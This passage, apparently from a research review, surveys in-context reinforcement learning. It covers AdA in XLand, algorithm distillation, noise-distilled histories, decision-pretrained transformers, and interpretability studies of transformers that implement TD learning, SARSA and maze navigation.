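However, extending the agent's memory had no benefit unless training also covered longer lifetimes. Agents trained on up to six episodes stopped improving after 13 episodes. Agents trained on up to 24 episodes, with memory extended to 7,200 steps, continued to improve in lifetimes of more than half an hour. The RL² maze agent had a similar limit.

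Task variety also mattered. Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks outperformed agents trained on 200 million, and the gap was wider for the larger network. In another experiment, all the tasks took place in one empty room, with the objects in thousands of different starting positions. Networks with more than 42 million transformer parameters did worse there than smaller ones. With varied floor plans, performance kept rising up to 75 million, the largest size tested. The two groups had different teachers, so the floor plans may not account for the whole difference.

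Most of these comparisons use one training run per setting. The team had trained a smaller AdA five times and found that the random starting weights made little difference, with a standard deviation of at most 0.04 in the median score.

### Learning from a demonstration

AdA can also learn from a demonstration. In the first episode, a fine-tuned copy of AdA controlled the player while AdA received the usual inputs, including the copy's actions and rewards. AdA then took over. Although it had never trained on demonstrations, it scored higher with one than without one on the median hand-written task, regardless of the number of episodes. It did not match the copy's performance.

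Demonstrations helped AdA with short walks to a goal and with tasks that needed one or two rules. When a task needed three or more, AdA usually remembered only some of them and went back to exploring. Long demonstrations did not help either, probably because they did not fit in its memory.

AdA showed a bias in one pair of tasks, where the player sees two cubes at the start and must then choose a path from which neither is visible. When the goal was the black cube on the left, AdA did well from early on. When it was the yellow cube on the right, AdA often took the left path for several episodes and earned nothing, according to the team's project page. After a single human demonstration, it reliably went right. The researchers do not know whether training had left it with a preference for black cubes or for objects on its left. In either case, AdA followed a habit from training for several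 episodes despite its stated goal and the lack of reward.

### Tasks it could not learn

People solved a few hand-written tasks that AdA could not. In one of them, Spacer Tool, the player has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it. The solution is to push them with a third object. Situations like this are extremely rare in XLand's training tasks.

In Transform to Transport, the player has the same problem but must turn one object into something safe to carry and then change it back. Human demonstrations of both tasks did not help AdA. The fine-tuned copy also failed both tasks, even with further training. Bauer and colleagues conclude that these tasks may be too different from the ones AdA trained on.

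AdA also solved a task that people could not. In Small Workstation, the player must combine eight objects on top of a plateau without knocking any off the edge. AdA succeeded in the version with visible rules, and the researchers attributed the human failures to the fine control the task requires.

### What the team measured and what it described

The scores come from 50 runs for each task and lifetime length, but the claims about how AdA behaves are supported by less evidence. The paper describes AdA's exploration as "hypothesis-driven", based on recordings in which AdA tries different combinations of objects, finds a solution or a dead end, and then repeats what worked. According to the project page, its videos show common patterns and do not represent every episode.

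A simple strategy of trying new pairs until one works, then reusing that pair, could produce similar recordings. The researchers did not compare AdA with such a strategy or look for hypotheses in its activations. The evidence therefore shows that AdA uses what it discovers, but not whether it represents possible rules and tests them.

Four tasks called Same Signature make the first part of this claim easier to check. They have the same world, objects, goal and number of fully hidden rules, so AdA starts each with the same kind of information. In one, bringing together two objects of the same colour produces the goal object. In another, two of the three rules are dead ends. If AdA ends up behaving differently in them, the reason must be what happened after it started.

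To study cooperation, the team trained a second AdA with 265 million transformer parameters on a mixture of one-player and two-player tasks. It improved with experience on almost 90% of the held-out two-player tasks. On 216 tasks that one player could solve alone, two copies of AdA did much better than AdA with a partner that acted at random. The team takes this as a sign that the copies divide the work. But a random partner can also set off a dead-end rule, which may explain some of the gap.

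The recordings are more direct evidence of teamwork. In one task, two copies of AdA had to pass objects to each other over a wall, and they learned to do this more efficiently when they had more episodes.

### What followed

Nikulin and colleagues pointed out that outside researchers could not easily repeat the experiment, because XLand is not public and five weeks of training is beyond most academic laboratories. To make similar research more accessible, they built XLand-MiniGrid, the grid worlds on which their recurrent agent struggled. They modelled the task generator on XLand's, and the worlds run on graphics chips at millions of steps a second. The ready-made benchmarks contain up to three million tasks each, with up to 18 rules per task.

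A typical task requires the agent to put a blue pyramid next to a purple square, which replaces both with a red circle, and then to put the red circle next to a green one. If it puts the purple square next to a yellow circle instead, it cannot solve the task in that episode. In the standard experiments, the agent does not see the goal or any of the rules, so it has to infer its goal from reward, which AdA never had to do. The agent also receives simple codes for nearby tiles instead of camera images, which makes seeing and moving much easier than in XLand.

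Other groups have adopted the benchmark. *XLand-100B* (2024) is a large dataset for in-context reinforcement learning built on it, and *No Regrets* (2024) uses its set of three million tasks to compare PLR with a newer way of choosing training tasks. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses it to test how well agents adapt to new situations. These projects use XLand's idea of combining rules and goals, but they do not test whether AdA's results hold up.

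New work on adaptive agents often uses smaller problems. *METTA* (October 2026) evaluates its agents on simulated running, robot-arm tasks and mazes. *OpenSocialJax* (October 2026) names XLand and AdA as predecessors of its environment, in which several agents adapt to changing rules and to each other.

Some researchers have applied this training method to language models. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains models with up to 14 billion parameters over several attempts at a task, then tests them on two games, Maze and Mastermind, that were absent from training. This is a stricter kind of test than AdA's, whose 1,000 test tasks came from the same generator as its training tasks.

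Hoppmann and Scholz's May 2026 history of meta-reinforcement learning still ends with AdA. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a reproduction of its results or an attempt to train a larger agent the same way in a comparable 3D world. A company may have tried privately, but the public evidence for AdA's abilities still comes from the team that built it.

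## Algorithm distillation: imitating a learner's whole history

RL² and AdA learned to adapt by playing many tasks while an outer algorithm trained them to earn more reward. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022), from another DeepMind team, produced a similar ability from recordings. The team saved everything that ordinary reinforcement learners did during training, from their first clumsy attempts to their last, and trained a transformer to predict each learner's next action. With its weights fixed, the transformer then improved at new tasks by trial and error, although it had not been trained to earn reward.

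### Recording the learners

The researchers draw many tasks from a family, such as all the places where a goal could be in a room, and start a separate learner on each. These learners run a conventional algorithm, called the source algorithm, which adjusts the weights of a network as experience comes in. The researchers store each learner's observations, actions and rewards in order. They then cut long stretches out of these learning histories and train a single transformer to minimize

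L(θ) = −∑ₙ ∑ₜ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ; θ)

Here n runs over the histories and t over the steps in each. The symbol a is the action the learner took, o is its current observation, h is everything that came before, and θ is the transformer's weights. The loss is large when the transformer gave a low probability to the action the learner took.

To test the transformer, the researchers freeze its weights and start it on a new task with an empty context. It picks an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and all three enter the context. Once the context is full, the oldest steps drop out. The network is small, with four layers, and represents each input as 64 numbers.

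### Why predicting actions leads to improvement

Suppose a learner moves towards the goal 30% of the time in one stretch of its training, 40% in the next and 50% in the one after. A model that has to predict the following stretch does best by predicting about 60%. Copying the latest behaviour would be slightly wrong every time, because the learner has since updated its weights. An accurate predictor therefore outputs a policy a little better than the one in its context. During testing, the context contains the model's own play. If the model has been moving towards the goal 50% of the time, it next does so about 60% of the time. That play then enters the context and leads to further improvement, until the improvement levels off as it did in the training histories.

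This works only if the context is long enough to show the learner improving. A learner's policy hardly changes within a single episode, so a model with a short context can only copy it. Laskin and colleagues found the first signs of learning when the context was about as long as one episode, but near-optimal learning needed a context of two to four episodes.

"In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation" also describes training the same transformer only on recordings of experts, which it calls expert distillation. Performance in these recordings stays flat across episodes, so the best prediction is that it will continue unchanged. Nearly every recorded episode succeeds, so the data contain almost no examples of what to do after a failure. On a new task the model has to search for the goal, which the experts never did.

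One experiment compared a model trained on expert play with one trained on learning histories. The researchers filled the context with recordings of the source algorithm at different points in its training, from nearly random play to nearly expert play, and let each model continue. The expert-trained model improved slightly and then stayed near the level of the recorded play. The model trained on learning histories reached nearly optimal play from every starting point, and it got there faster when the recorded play was better.

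### The tasks and the results

| Environment | What the agent has to do | Source algorithm | Result compared with RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial bandit | Find the arms that pay among 10, in 100 pulls | UCB | Both learn on familiar machines; only distillation copes with the shifted ones |
| Dark Room | Find an invisible goal in a 9 × 9 grid, knowing only its own position | A3C, 100 parallel actors | Same final level |
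| Dark Room (Hard) | The same in a 17 × 17 grid, with a single reward per episode | A3C, 100 parallel actors | Same final level |
| Dark Key-to-Door | Find an invisible key, then an invisible door | A3C, 100 parallel actors | Same final level |
| Watermaze | Find a hidden platform in a 3D pool from camera images | DQN, 16 parallel actors | Within 13% |

RL² trained for a billion steps of interaction with the environment, and Laskin and colleagues treated its final performance as a rough upper limit. The distilled transformer never interacted with an environment during training. It learned from 2,000 recorded histories in the dark rooms and 4,000 in Watermaze. Expert distillation mostly failed to improve, though it gained a little in Dark Key-to-Door, where the agent starts each episode at a random place and sometimes lands next to the key.

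In the bandit task, the rewarding arms were odd-numbered 95% of the time in training and even-numbered 95% of the time in the test. RL² had learned to expect rewards from the odd arms and did badly. The distilled model did nearly as well as UCB, probably because UCB, which favours rarely tried arms, doesn't use results from earlier bandits, and a good imitation of it doesn't either.

In-context learning depended heavily on the number of training tasks. Dark Key-to-Door has 6,561 possible combinations of key and door. Models trained on 18 or fewer did not learn in context on new ones. Models trained on 37 to 151 learned somewhat, and those trained on 1,212 and 2,424 did best.

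### A simpler rule

The LessWrong post *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* responds to readers who took the result as strong evidence of a mesa-optimizer. It points out that the Dark Room tasks differ only in where the goal is, so once the context includes a rewarded episode, it contains everything there is to learn about the task. The model can therefore follow a rule: if an earlier episode ended in reward, go back to that spot, and otherwise wander. The post conjectures that the model learned roughly this rule, plus a tendency to play badly when the play in the context looks like a beginner's.

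This seems right to me for Dark Room, and a similar rule with two spots to remember covers Dark Key-to-Door. The bandit is harder to explain this way, since arms pay at random and one win isn't enough to tell which is best. Still, a transformer that has learned to copy UCB has learned a rule for bandits. The author's standard for a mesa-optimizer was that a model trained on Dark Room should learn something quite different in context, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes, and Laskin and colleagues did not test that.

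The post's author also doubted that the approach would scale, because the model loses anything that drops out of its context. A model with room for only a few episodes cannot estimate how a large, random environment behaves.

### Why the copy learned faster than the original

The distilled model needed far fewer steps on a new task than the source algorithm, although the source ended up slightly better. Laskin and colleagues attribute the model's speed to the source's parallel actors. A3C ran 100 copies of the agent at once and learned from all of them. Episodes in Dark Room last 20 steps, so each episode in a single actor's history reflects progress from 2,000 steps across all the actors. The transformer imitated these single-actor histories, so it learned to improve at the same rate per episode.

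To check that this was not the full explanation, the team trained A3C with one actor on 2,048 Dark Key-to-Door tasks for 2,000 episodes each. They kept only every tenth episode, so 200 episodes covered the progress of 2,000. The model trained on this data again learned much faster than the source algorithm.

But skipping episodes only sets the pace to copy. The model still has to manage without the experience that was left out, and a derivation in a later paper helps to see how. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, reach the same Bayesian average for actions that Ortega and colleagues derived for predictions:

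P(a | x) = ∑ᴍ P(M | x) · P(a | x, M)

where x is the context, M the task and a the action the source algorithm takes.

If the context holds the learner's complete history, this formula reduces to the source algorithm's own behaviour. A learning algorithm gets information about its task only from its own experience, so P(a | x, M) is the same for every M. A perfect imitator of complete histories would therefore learn exactly as fast as the original. Task inference matters when part of the history is missing, such as the data from the 99 other actors, the skipped episodes, or the steps that dropped out of the context. The source algorithm learned from that data, but the model has no access to it and can infer what it contained only from knowledge of what tasks in this family are like.

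In the dark rooms, A3C starts from random weights, with no prior information that there is one fixed goal, so it needs many small updates before it reliably reaches it. The transformer has learned from thousands of histories that a reward marks the goal and that the goal stays put. The gain in speed thus needs both learning histories and enough training tasks. The experiment on the number of training tasks supports this, since histories of the same kind from 18 tasks or fewer produced no learning on new tasks.

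The comparison also leaves out the training needed to produce the recordings. At 50 steps per episode, the single-actor experiment used about 205 million steps of A3C before the transformer took any. That is worthwhile for someone with thousands of similar tasks still to solve, but not for someone with a handful.

### Histories made from noise

If the model mostly needs to see play that improves, its training histories may not have to come from a real learner. In *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) took a program that knew where the goal was and replaced its moves with random ones at a rate that fell gradually from 100% to zero. A transformer trained on these artificial histories learned new tasks in context in Dark Room, Key-to-Door and Watermaze (for Watermaze, a trained agent took the place of the program).

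The transformer also learned from demonstrators that never became good. In one Dark Room experiment, the noise stopped falling when the demonstrator was at about 40% of the best possible score, an average return of 6.36, and the transformer reached 14.08. In Key-to-Door, it scored 1.74 after learning from a demonstrator that scored 1.0. When the demonstrator reached only 15% of the best score, and so hardly ever got to the door, the transformer did not learn to open it.

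A model that reproduced such histories exactly would also reproduce the remaining noise and stop at the demonstrator's level. One possible explanation for the gain is that random moves are spread evenly over all the actions, so the demonstrator's intended move is still the most likely one, and a model that favours likely actions filters out the noise. A commenter on the LessWrong post had offered a similar guess about why Laskin and colleagues' model imitated a weak player so poorly.

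Faster improvement in the training histories also helped, but only up to a point. With the total amount of data held constant, 2,000 episodes per goal worked best. Histories of 200 episodes contained too little exploration, and in histories of 4,000 or 10,000 the improvement was so gradual that the model had trouble picking it up.

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of agents in changing environments, calls the distribution of histories the method's critical design variable. Other researchers have adjusted this distribution by selecting among real histories, as in *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The survey warns against discarding episodes just because their returns are low, since some of them show when old experience stopped being valid.

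### Adding a planner

The distilled transformer also copies the source algorithm's slowness. Gradient-based learners change their policies slowly, sometimes by design, and keep making a mistake for a while after they have the information to avoid it. Son, Lee and Kim (2025) tried to fix this in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*. Their transformer still imitates a model-free learner (PPO), but it also learns to predict the next observation, reward and return. Before each move, a hand-written search procedure samples several actions, uses the transformer to predict their consequences, and takes the first step of the most promising path.

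The planning is added when the agent plays, and the transformer does not learn it from a planner. On five robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, planning raised algorithm distillation's average success rate only slightly, from 82% to 84%. It raised the rate of a different imitation method, which predicts high-level decisions, from 92% to 97%.

The choice of source algorithm made a much bigger difference, because an imitator depends on having good behavior to imitate. When Son and colleagues replaced PPO with SAC, which they had not tuned for these tasks, the second method's success rate on the sweeping task fell from 96% to 4%, and adding planning did not help (3%).

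### Larger datasets and longer memories

*XLand-100B* contains learning histories for 28,876 grid-world tasks modelled on AdA's, about 112 billion steps in all. Recording them took 50,000 GPU-hours. Many tasks were too hard for a learner starting from scratch, so the team first trained one agent on 65,000 tasks with the rules visible, then hid the rules and recorded its further training on each task.

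Algorithm distillation got modest results on this data. On a simpler companion set of 10,000 tasks, the model's average return on new tasks rose from about 0.28 to 0.4 over 500 episodes, while the source learners had finished at 0.92 on their own tasks. On the main dataset, the model reached a similar level sooner. It also had trouble with training tasks with many rules, so poor generalization can't be the only problem.

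In *Vintix*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) used the noise method to make histories for 87 control tasks, including simulated walking, robot arms, two-handed manipulation and industrial processes. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on these histories. Starting with an empty context, the model improved to nearly the demonstrators' level on the training tasks. It also adapted to changes in gravity and viscosity unseen in training, although it needed more episodes. It could not yet handle significantly new tasks.

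Ma and colleagues addressed the limited context with a model that keeps recent steps in full and uses a second transformer to compress older ones into a fixed number of memory slots. They tested it on a bandit task with 50 useful pulls, then 50 steps of meaningless actions without reward, then 50 more pulls. Ordinary algorithm distillation with a short context forgot the first 50 pulls and had to explore again. The version with compressed memory carried on, and it still matched UCB when the interruption was two or four times as long as in training, while a model with a long ordinary context got much worse. In most environments, the compressed-memory version needed less than a fifth of the computation per action. Ma and colleagues say its main weakness is unstable training.

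Work on the method continues in other directions, for instance in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### A loss without reward

The loss in algorithm distillation has no term for the return, unlike the outer training objectives of RL² and AdA. Rewards are only inputs, which help the model predict the source learner's next action. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the base objective is accurate prediction. A model that found the goal sooner than the source learner did at the same stage of its training would have a higher loss.

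The outer training therefore pushes the network to imitate whatever the source algorithm did, even where that falls short of good exploration or the Bayes-optimal policy. The trained network still raises its reward on new tasks, so developers cannot rule out a learner inside a network by choosing a prediction objective. Training data that show someone learning are enough to produce one. Demski made this point about GPT-3 in 2020 on general grounds, and algorithm distillation is a small, controlled case of it. Whether imitating a reward-seeker also makes a network seek reward is a separate question.

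In the noise experiments, the program that produced the dark-room histories had the goal's location and did not use reward. Reward was useful to the transformer only as a clue to where that program was heading. The transformer still learned to use it, and when it played on its own, it searched until it found a reward and then returned to get more.

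## Decision-pretrained transformers: predicting the best action from past data

A transformer trained by algorithm distillation copies a learner's actions, including its mistakes. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a model, the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT), to read recorded experience from an unknown task and predict the best action, the one an expert who knew the task would take. DPT explores when it plays new tasks, even though its training doesn't reward exploration.

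### Training and use

To make a training example, the researchers draw a task and record some interactions with it. They then pick a state at random, called the query state, and label it with the best action there. The recorded interactions can come from random play, an expert or a learning algorithm. The training minimizes

L(θ) = −E[ ∑ⱼ log M(a* | s, Dⱼ; θ) ]

Here M is the probability that the transformer with weights θ assigns to the best action a* in the query state s. Dⱼ is the first j steps of the recording, so the model learns to predict from short recordings as well as long ones.

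If data from the new task already exists, the trained model reads it and takes the action it predicts is most likely to be the best (offline use). Otherwise, the model starts with an empty dataset, picks each action at random according to its predicted probabilities, and adds every finished episode to the dataset (online use).

### Why the model explores

Posterior sampling, one of the methods compared with RL², draws one task that fits the evidence and follows the best policy for that task for a whole episode. Exact posterior sampling usually takes too much computation for larger problems.

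A small bandit shows why DPT should behave the same way. In half of the training tasks the left arm pays with probability 0.8 and the right arm with 0.4, and in the other half the odds are reversed. Suppose 1,000 training examples each contain a single pull of the left arm, and the pull lost. To get such examples, a researcher must discard the wins, so it is easier to start with 1,000 pulls of the left arm and count:

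| | Left arm is better | Right arm is better |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 500 |
| Left arm wins | 400 | 200 |
| Left arm loses | 100 | 300 |

Of the 400 examples with a loss, 300 have the label "right". The model cannot tell these examples apart, so its loss is lowest when it predicts "right" with probability 0.75. Bayes' rule also gives a probability of 0.75 that the right arm is better, and a posterior sampler would pull it 75% of the time. In general, the best prediction is

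P(a | s, D) = ∑τ P(τ | D) · π*τ(a | s)

where τ runs over the tasks and π*τ is the best policy for task τ. This is the average that Ortega and colleagues derived for copying an expert.

After a win on the left arm, the model would still pull the right arm a third of the time. It explores because the data don't yet show which label is correct, and it stops once they do.

This kind of exploration doesn't account for the value of information. In Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit, one arm reveals which arm is best but is never the best itself, so it never appears as a label. A model that fits the labels perfectly would never pull that arm, although RL² learned to.

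### Keeping to one guess

In tasks with several steps, the simple version of DPT differs from posterior sampling. If an agent is in the middle of a corridor and does not know which end has the goal, a posterior sampler picks an end and walks there. This version of DPT makes a new prediction at every step, so it could step left, then right, then left again.

Lee and colleagues fix this in their theory by also showing the model the states and actions of the current episode. During training, those actions come from the best policy for the task. If the model's first move is to the left, it treats this as evidence that the goal is on the left and keeps going. They prove that this version behaves exactly like posterior sampling under three conditions:

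- The model fits the training distribution perfectly.
- The training data cover every situation that can come up.
- Whoever recorded the interactions chose actions only from what they had observed, without secret knowledge of the task.

The experiments used the simpler version, which the researchers call a convenient approximation.

The proof lets them borrow a known guarantee for posterior sampling. For tasks with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 on average, the expected regret over K episodes is at most of order

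C · H^(3/2) · S · √(A·K)

ignoring logarithmic factors. Because K is under a square root, four times as many episodes only double the bound on total regret, so the bound on regret per episode halves. C limits how much more common any task can be in testing than in training. If a test task never occurred in training, no finite C exists and the guarantee does not apply.

### Bandit results

The first experiments used bandits with five arms, average payouts between 0 and 1, and noisy rewards. The model was a small four-layer transformer trained on recordings of up to 500 randomly chosen pulls. When it chose its own pulls on new bandits, its regret matched that of Thompson sampling and UCB. When given fixed data, it also matched Thompson sampling, and it beat a rule that picks the arm with the highest average so far, which may be high only because of a few lucky pulls.

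In another experiment, the average payouts of ten arms all depended on the same two hidden numbers, so pulling one arm gave information about the others. The training recordings came from a version of Thompson sampling that treated the arms as unrelated, but DPT still learned to use the connection. It clearly beat that algorithm and came close to LinUCB, which has the connection built in. This makes sense because DPT was trained to predict the best arm, not to copy the recorded pulls.

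The model's caution also depended on its training data. Lee and colleagues trained a second model on recordings with extra pulls of the best arm, as if an expert had made some of them. On new datasets of this kind, it behaved like LCB, a cautious rule that avoids arms with little data. This is sensible if experts produced the data, since they would have pulled good arms often. The first model, trained without the extra pulls, continued to behave like Thompson sampling.

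### Navigation and unfamiliar tasks

The next test used a 10 × 10 version of Dark Room with episodes of 100 steps, in which the agent earns 1 for every step it spends at the hidden goal. The researchers trained DPT on 80 goal positions and tested it on the other 20. Random play earned an average of 1.1, while DPT earned 61.5 when given recordings of that play as context. Algorithm distillation did worse with random recordings, since it learns to improve on the play in its context rather than jump to the best policy. When the agents had to collect their own data, DPT learned faster than algorithm distillation and ended with a higher return than RL², although RL² had trained for lifetimes of only four episodes.

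DPT also learned faster than both in Miniworld, a 3D room where the agent sees camera images and has to find out which of four coloured boxes gives a reward. Only four tasks were possible, and the training data included all of them.

Lee and colleagues also changed the tasks in ways the training had not covered:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Dark Room with the effects of the actions shuffled in new ways | Return of 83, the best possible, after reading 100 recorded steps |
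| Demonstrations of two routes, but a goal that neither reaches | The model combined parts of both into a route to the goal |
| More or less noise in the bandit rewards | About as robust as Thompson sampling |
| Bandit rewards of only 0 or 1 | Still performed well |

The Dark Room result goes beyond the theory. An exact posterior sampler that considered only the 80 training goals would never sample any of the other 20. The network must have learned something more general, such as "go to the place where the reward was". But the new goals lay among the old ones in the same grid, so this is a modest step beyond recognizing a training task.

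Other models have transferred less well. In *Transformers as Decision Makers*, Lin, Bai and Mei (2024) noticed in early experiments that their transformers did poorly when the reward distribution changed or the task ran longer than in training. *Vintix II* (2026) extends DPT to several domains of control tasks, using 3.2 times as much data as Polubarov and colleagues' original Vintix. Its model works with or without demonstrations but cannot transfer to entirely new domains because the sizes of its inputs and outputs are fixed.

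### Is it really posterior sampling?

To test whether trained models match the theory, Chen and colleagues sorted each recording from the lowest reward to the highest, or replaced an arm's rewards with different numbers that had the same total. Neither change should affect a posterior sampler, because its choices depend only on each arm's number of pulls and total reward. Both changes shifted DPT's probabilities systematically, for every length of recording.

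Each test used 5,000 bandits, enough to detect very small shifts, so the tests do not show that the errors matter for performance. The sensitivity to order may also come from the network's design, because Chen and colleagues' main models received the position of each step as input and the original DPT did not. When they built a network that ignores order, sorting no longer had any effect, but replacing the rewards still did.

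They also trained two variants that predict rewards as well as actions, so that each could simulate future pulls. Simulated data contain no new information, so on average they should leave a posterior sampler's probabilities unchanged. One variant failed this test in every setting and the other in all but two.

The test is biased against the first variant, which learned only the rewards of the best arm and so predicts too high a reward for whichever arm it picks. In the two-armed example, even a perfect model of this type would lower its probability for the left arm from 25% to about 24.6% after one imagined pull. The other variant learned to continue recordings of Thompson sampling and does not have this problem.

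### When this kind of training works

Lin and colleagues studied algorithm distillation and DPT together. In both methods, one policy produces the recordings and an expert supplies the actions to predict. The researchers prove that the model learns to imitate the expert's average choice given what the model can see. In algorithm distillation, this means the model imitates the source algorithm. In DPT, it imitates Thompson sampling, even if the recorded play is poor.

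Their bound on the difference in total reward between the trained model and this target is

c · T² · √R · ( √(log(N·T/δ)/n) + √ε )

T is the number of steps, n is the number of recordings, N measures how many different policies the network can represent, and ε measures how far the best of them falls short of the target. The bound fails with probability at most δ, and c is a constant.

R, the distribution ratio, measures how much the recordings differ from what the target policy would have produced. If each recorded pull was chosen by flipping a coin between two arms and the target always pulls the same arm, R is 2ᵀ for T pulls, or 1,024 for ten and about 10⁶⁰ for 200. If half the recordings come from the target policy, R is at most 2. Lin and colleagues recommend adding such recordings, and in their bandit experiment half the recordings came from Thompson sampling. But DPT learned well from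 random pulls in the earlier experiments, so the bound can be far too pessimistic.

They also prove that transformers of moderate size can carry out algorithms such as LinUCB and Thompson sampling, but not that training produces transformers that do. Other researchers have studied whether it does by tracing the circuits of a trained model. In the bandit experiment, the model matched Thompson sampling, but UCB did better than both.

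### Who knows the best action?

DPT needs training tasks whose best actions are known. The best actions are easy to find in Dark Room, where a short program can walk to a known goal, but hard to find in most practical tasks. Using them as labels also means that much of the optimization happens before the transformer sees any data. If a planner computes the labels, the network can learn to output good actions without doing any planning.

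Lee and colleagues also tried getting the labels from ordinary reinforcement learning, by training a separate PPO agent on each of the 80 Dark Room goals and using its choices as the best actions. The resulting model did about as well as the original and better than algorithm distillation with the same data. Lin and colleagues prove that labels estimated from a full recording can also work, with an extra error that depends on how good the estimates are.

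Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, removed the labels. Their model learns to predict the recorded actions, but good actions count for more. Each has the weight

w = exp(A/η)

where A is the action's advantage, meaning how much more reward it leads to than the recorded policy usually earns from that state. With η = 1, an action with an advantage of 1 counts about seven times as much as one with an advantage of −1. The recordings don't contain advantages, so a second transformer estimates them.

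This model matched Thompson sampling on bandits. On two navigation tasks and two control tasks, it was often comparable to DPT, even though it had no labels for the best action. The theory guarantees only that the model improves on the recorded policy when the advantages are small. The weights also can't help the model learn an action that never appears in the recordings.

*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) replaces the rewards in the context with preferences that indicate which of the available options is better. The first version still needs labels for the best action and generalizes well to new tasks. The paper then develops training methods that need neither rewards nor labels.

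## What researchers found inside transformers that learn from reward

Lin and colleagues proved that there are weights with which a transformer carries out Thompson sampling, but training may arrive at quite different weights that earn about as much reward. To find out what a trained network computes, researchers have to read its weights, or decode its activations and then alter them to see whether its behaviour changes as expected. They have done this for only a few networks, and found that the computation differs from one network to the next.

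### Weights that carry out temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates how much reward will follow each state. After every step it computes the reward prediction error, which most neuroscientists link to dopamine, and adjusts its estimate for the previous state by a fraction of that error. In a simple version, each state s has a list of features φ(s), its estimated value is the weighted sum V(s) = w·φ(s), and learning adjusts the weights w.

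At the University of Virginia, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, derived weights with which a transformer does this as it reads. The input has one column for each step of recorded experience. The column contains the features of the state, the discounted features of the next state and, at the bottom, the reward. A last column holds the state whose value the network has to estimate. Each layer compares the columns and changes only their bottom numbers. After l layers, the bottom number in a column of experience is

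R + γ wₗ·φ(next) − wₗ·φ(now)

This is the prediction error for that step, given the weights wₗ that l rounds of learning would have produced. The bottom number in the last column is the negative of the value estimate. So each layer does one round of TD learning on the whole context, although w never appears in the network's activations.

Suppose the recording shows an agent moving from A to B without reward and then from B to the end with a reward of 1. Both values start at 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and each layer corrects the full error. In the first layer, the error is 0 for A and 1 for B, so B's value becomes 1. In the second layer, A's error is 0.9, so its value becomes 0.9. The effect of the reward moves back one state per layer, so a shallow network of this type can't assign credit over long distances.

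The researchers then trained a three-layer transformer on 4,000 randomly generated tasks, each a small chain of states. They rewarded only accurate value estimates and left all the weights free to change. On average across 30 runs, the learned weights closely matched the derived ones, apart from scale. The same architecture could have run a related method, residual gradient, but training did not produce it. TD learning also emerged with the standard form of attention, although the proofs use a simplified one. It did not emerge when the transition probabilities or the features were the same in every task.

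This is good evidence that training can build a known learning algorithm into a network without anyone asking for it. But the network only estimates the value of a fixed policy and chooses no actions. The researchers' proof about training covers a single layer, and it shows that training stays within a certain family of weights after reaching it, but not that training reaches it.

### From estimating values to improving a policy

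Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, extended the construction to algorithms that choose actions. One of them, SARSA, estimates the value of each action in each state:

w ← w + (α/n) ∑ᵢ [rᵢ₊₁ + γ w·φᵢ₊₁ − w·φᵢ] φᵢ

Here φᵢ is the features of the i-th state-action pair, n is the number of recorded steps and α is the step size. Liang and Lai prove that a single attention layer can compute this update exactly. It can also compute an actor-critic update, which adjusts a value estimate and a separate policy.

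The transformer receives the last 20 steps of experience and the current w, and outputs the new w. An ordinary program then uses the new w to pick actions, collects 20 more steps and runs the transformer again. The transformer is thus one component of a learner that also includes the loop and the rule for choosing actions.

Liang and Lai trained the transformer to copy the output of SARSA. They prove that this training converges if it starts close enough to the right weights and the training tasks are varied enough. In their experiments with 5,000 random tasks, the weights converged to the predicted pattern from small random starting values. On 100 new tasks, the transformer's returns closely followed SARSA's. It also found the shortest safe path around a cliff, a task unlike those it was trained on.

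A network trained to reproduce SARSA's output will naturally learn to compute SARSA, so this finding is weaker evidence than the TD result of what emerges by itself. For the actor-critic version, the researchers also helped the transformer by including terms in its input that describe how each action's probability depends on the policy's parameters. When they replaced these with plain features of the policy, the transformer no longer learned the exact update.

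### A transformer that finds its way through mazes

Fewer researchers have examined transformers that choose their own actions after being given information about a new task. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) at Harvard examined one with three layers. Like the decision-pretrained transformer, it was trained to predict the best action in a query state from recorded exploration.

There were two kinds of task, with a separate network for each. In the first, a reward lies at an unknown place in a 5 × 5 grid. In the second, based on a maze that mice learn quickly, the agent moves through a tree maze where the path splits in two at every junction and the reward is at one of the end points. The training mazes had some branches missing, while the test maze was complete, with seven levels and 127 places. The network receives each place as a list of ten numbers, which are new in every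 task, so it cannot recognize a place from training. Nearby places have similar numbers.

In the grids, the network got close to the best possible return after the reward had appeared once in the recording. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action, did much worse even when trained on the same recordings until it stopped improving. Fang and Rajan expected this gap because Q-learning starts every task with no knowledge of grids.

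The network also took shortcuts. When the recording showed only a roundabout path to the reward, it took the shortest route in over 60% of test runs, often through squares missing from the recording. Random actions would have followed the shortest route 2% of the time.

In the mazes, the transformer also did better than Q-learning in places the explorer had visited only after leaving the reward for the last time. Q-learning did badly there because it passes value backwards along recorded moves, and no series of recorded moves led from those places to the reward. The transformer probably did better because it had learned in training that every move can be reversed.

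### Why Fang and Rajan rejected value estimates and path planning

The researchers first tested whether the network estimates values, as a model-free learner would, by training linear decoders to predict the value of the query state from the network's activations. This value is γᵈ, where d is the number of moves to the reward.

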